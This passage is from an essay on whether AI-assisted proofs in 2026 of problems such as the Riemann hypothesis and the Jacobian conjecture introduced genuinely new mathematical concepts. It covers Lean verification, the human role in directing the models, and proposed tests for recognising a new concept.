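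Existing historical models can't be used for this test because their training texts are too recent. The books that Luo and colleagues collected begin in 1700, more than a century after Bombelli, and the other models' texts are mostly from the nineteenth century or later. A model of the 1530s would have to learn from far less text. About 30,000 editions printed before 1501 survive, which at 50,000 words each would come to 1.5 billion words, with many works counted several times. Hla's model had 22 billion tokens and still couldn't answer hard school science questions. The next four decades of printing would add more, but most learned books were in Latin, and some of the mathematics survives only in manuscripts. Modern editions often come with notes, and one footnote about imaginary numbers would spoil the experiment.

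The cutoff year would also change what the model has to discover. A model trained on text from before 1545 would have to find both Cardano's formula and a way to use it when the square root of a negative number appears. Text up to 1571 would include the formula, Cardano's calculation with 5 + √−15, and his opinion that such numbers are useless, so the model would only have to find Bombelli's step.

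A small agent that learns algebra from scratch needs no books, so it can't pick up complex numbers from later ones. Dabelow and Ueda's calculator could be a starting point if someone removed i from its constants and complex arithmetic from SymPy, but their published results go no further than linear equations.

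## Whether recent machine proofs of open problems needed new concepts

Current language models were trained on text about complex numbers, but researchers can still give them problems that nobody has solved, and in 2026 models solved a great many. *The Two-Board Problem* reports no known case of an AI system producing a new axiom that extends mathematics, and predicts that such a discovery would make headlines everywhere.

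Taken literally, his claim holds even for the year's biggest result. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, the proof-checking language that AlphaProof also uses. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

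But complex numbers would also fail this test, because Lean's library Mathlib defines them as pairs of real numbers with their own multiplication rule, which takes a definition but no new axiom. A better test is to look for a new definition that lets mathematicians do something they couldn't do before, which Asvin G. calls an explicit concept.

### How far people have checked the results

De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* lists the year's breakthroughs, starting in May, when AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down. In this version, an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*,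 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted on the same day their own papers on fluid equations with an outside force.

The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians were using Lean in the Navier–Stokes papers as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Buckmaster held back one result because Lean hadn't yet verified it. In November he and Alpöge announced a solution that Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

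On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems, according to Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of them and warned that the others could contain errors. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) uses one of OpenAI's formalised theorems only as a hypothesis, because its author had not examined the proof or the formalisation.

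The Riemann proof has been checked much more closely. The day after its release, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

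The original code had about 17 million lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a week, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to produce a more readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. The compact version also passed independent checks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written 265 pages for human readers with help from several AI systems, but the account is still incomplete because some intermediate results lack a readable proof.

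Formal checking makes an error in a proof very unlikely, but it doesn't identify which steps were new. Judging novelty still requires people who know the older mathematics.

### A counterexample made of ordinary polynomials

In July, Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its present form from 1939. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches volume around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first, so the first never sends two different points to the same place.

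Alpöge posted the counterexample on social media, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces it. It sends the point (x, y, z) to (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Multiplying out the determinant gives −2 at every point. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nothing can reverse it. For the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and

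A = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

B = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The last two of the three points give the same values of A, B and C because of a symmetry. Changing the signs of x and y leaves A unchanged and reverses the signs of B and C, so if B and C are zero at one point, all three have the same values at its mirror point.

The counterexample was hard to find, but it introduces no new kind of object. It consists of three polynomials, which are what the conjecture is about, and a mathematician in 1939 could have checked it by hand. Claude may have used a helpful idea to find it, but the formulas don't show one. The mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune (2026) that one can check that it's correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

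### Old tools in the quasi-Riemann proof

The best-studied machine proof came from OpenAI's October release and concerns the Riemann zeta function, which takes one complex number and returns another. The Riemann hypothesis says that, apart from the negative even integers, the function is zero only at numbers with real part 1/2. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that the real parts of the zeros never exceed some fixed bound below 1. OpenAI's model proved this for the bound 7/8.

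The positions of the zeros limit how far the count of primes can differ from the standard estimate. For primes up to 10^16, ignoring logarithmic factors, the full hypothesis limits the error to roughly 10^8, and the 7/8 result limits it to roughly 10^14. Earlier theorems excluded zeros only from a region that gets thinner and thinner at greater heights, so they never gave a fixed bound below 1 on the zeros' real parts.

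The proof works with numbers of the form a + b√−3, where a and b are rational. The quantity under Cardano's cube root for x³ − 3x − 1 = 0 is such a number, so the proof starts with the kind of number a Two-Board agent would have to invent. According to *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof forms an average from cubic theta series, which are infinite sums with many symmetries. It then uses two polynomials to detect zeros and estimates their average size. A first version gives 11/12, and a modified average improves this to 7/8.

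*Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the earlier work behind these tools. Patterson constructed the cubic theta functions in 1977, and he and Heath-Brown used related methods on sums of cube-root symbols in 1979. In 2024, Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł developed summation formulas for a similar purpose.

*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that one would. In the article, Dunn, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Radziwiłł nonetheless described its implications as "staggering", because most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this weaker one. In *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times), Jonathan Keating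 of the University of Oxford says that people had toyed with many of the ingredients but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them.

By the end of November, at least four papers by other researchers had improved, extended or simplified the method. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (2026) replaces the cubic sums with sums based on fourth roots and takes one estimate from earlier work instead of deriving it again. This shortens the proof but gives the much weaker number 599/600. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extends the argument to other number systems.

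The follow-up papers show that the combination in this machine result is useful beyond its first example. They also support Dunn's judgement, since another author could replace a main ingredient with a known, related one and still get a proof. So far, others have reused an arrangement of tools rather than a new kind of object.

### A new idea after a failed one

Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis. In August, an unreleased version of Claude raised this bound to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that the result draws on decades of earlier research. But James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", and that the result seemed to provide one.

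Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) contains a transcript from one stage of this work. One copy of Claude, directed by another, spent about three and a half hours on a suggested way to bound the zeros that violate the hypothesis. It found that the suggestion didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't mentioned.

This is a good example of learning from how an attempt fails. A separate record from Anthropic lists other abandoned routes with short reasons, such as "underdetermined" and "a numerical laboratory, no mechanism". Language models can use such notes later in the same project without further training. But the transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning, so it doesn't show how Claude came to turn the object around.

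### The disputed case of the Riemann hypothesis

In March 2026, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. So a proof of an open problem doesn't necessarily contain a new concept.

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new proof of a similar statement in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov had to limit the number N of solutions to an equation. His method has three steps:

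1. Construct a polynomial, not identically zero, that vanishes m times at every solution. (For example, (x − 5)³ vanishes three times at x = 5.)
2. Use the fact that a polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so mN ≤ D.
3. Conclude that N is at most D/m.

If a polynomial of degree 10,300 vanishes 100 times at each solution, there can be at most 103 solutions, compared with a limit of 10,300 if it vanished only once at each.

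Derivatives detect these repeated zeros. A polynomial vanishes three times at a point if it and its first two derivatives are all zero there. But whole numbers have no derivatives, so Stepanov's method doesn't carry over to them directly.

Alpöge writes that he and Claude replaced repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians most.

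On this account, the proof applies Stepanov's idea in a field where a crucial part of it had no counterpart, using a substitute built from existing operations. The substitute might count as a new concept even though theta lifts are old. Alpöge also says they first worked in a simplified setting with two quite different ideas, one of them "new and shocking", and that he then steered them to a similar situation in the real problem.

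His description needs independent support, because he acknowledges that he hasn't mastered much of the mathematics and warns that his timeline partly paraphrases a summary by Claude and "might make zero sense". Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. Maynard thought it was too early to distinguish deep conceptual work from existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said that mathematicians know it's correct but "don't know what the proof is".

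The shorter versions also don't settle whether the proof needed new concepts. The code shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000, a factor of more than 200, but this may not be due to a powerful concept. Alpöge says the original code contained a lot of unnecessary material, and removing it would shorten the proof without adding any ideas.

### What the proofs show about reward and vocabulary

All of these models were trained on modern mathematics. Theta lifts are intermediate concepts for the Riemann hypothesis, just as √−1 is for the cubic, because they don't appear in the problem's statement and a solver has to bring them in from elsewhere. The proofs show that a machine can bring in such concepts to solve problems that experts had failed to solve for generations, at least when the literature already defines the concepts. That is a much stronger result than AlphaProof's success with school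 competition problems, but it doesn't show what a model would do if nobody had defined complex numbers or theta lifts.

How much the machine did alone is also unclear. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a press report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Alpöge chose the direction and recognised the useful analogy, and by his account Claude outpaced him near the end. An expert who says which path looks promising gives the model feedback on unfinished work, and a model gets no such feedback in the Two-Board Problem.

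Little is public about the role of reinforcement learning. Alpöge's statement describes his work with Claude and doesn't discuss how Anthropic trained it. Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. OpenAI attributes its October manuscripts to an internal model. The decisive steps could have come partly from reading, reinforcement learning, long search or human direction, and the published proofs don't separate these causes. We therefore can't tell from the proofs whether reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable or creates new ones.

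### Recognising a new concept

Novelty alone is a poor test of whether a definition introduces an important concept. Any long formal proof contains new definitions, and most only name something the author needs a few lines later. A definition matters if it turns out to be useful elsewhere.

Hadari and Koberda give two examples of how long this can take to become clear. Robert Langlands proposed a collection of conjectures in a seventeen-page handwritten letter that has since led to thousands of pages of mathematics. David Kazhdan introduced a condition called Property (T), which at first looks like an obscure statement about symmetry. It later gave mathematicians a way to distinguish many "large" groups from "small" ones, which Kazhdan's original paper didn't fully spell out.

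In early December 2026, mathematicians could not yet safely judge whether the Riemann proof needed new concepts. They were in much the same position as someone judging √−1 two weeks after Bombelli published his *Algebra*, who would have seen a trick for solving a few cubics. The quasi-Riemann proof is safer to judge because specialists can already name its ingredients and where they came from.

Counting later papers can overstate or understate the value of a proof's concepts. The work on the de Bruijn–Newman constant uses OpenAI's 7/8 result but none of the ideas in its proof, so it is evidence that the theorem is useful but not about the value of the proof's concepts. That work also soon became outdated. It showed that the constant is at most 0.13963 if the 7/8 result holds, whereas the Riemann hypothesis implies that it is at most zero. Alpöge's proof also supersedes the 7/8 result for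 the zeta function itself, so if people stop improving the October method, it may be because they have something better.

A definition's effect on proof length could give an earlier indication. Researchers could remove the definition from the compact Riemann proof, write out everything it abbreviates, and measure how much longer the proof becomes. This measure resembles the score that Stitch uses to choose functions. It would identify definitions that shorten one proof considerably, though a definition could score well and never be useful again.

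Hadari and Koberda propose gathering another kind of evidence by building communities of artificial mathematicians with different abilities, starting concepts and standards, letting them develop separately, and comparing the results. If several communities arrived at the same concept, that concept would be less likely to be an accident of one community's history. For the cubic, such an experiment could show whether different solvers tend towards √−1 or something like Viète's cosines, provided the communities started with neither.

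Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for autonomous mathematical discovery that require more than good proofs. Among other things, an agent must propose new definitions, pick out a few as interesting, and give reasons for its choice. Some independent test must then support that choice. The agent should also be able to add its discoveries to what it knows and continue to make new ones. Its discoveries must go beyond what it knew at the start but needn't be new to humans, so rediscovering complex numbers would count.

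The well-known machine proofs of 2026 only partly test whether an agent can develop useful concepts that earn no feedback, because people chose the problems. Riemann had decided in 1859 that the zeros of his function were worth understanding, and a proof checker could verify a finished proof. An agent that introduced √−1 would have to decide for itself that the new number was worth keeping.
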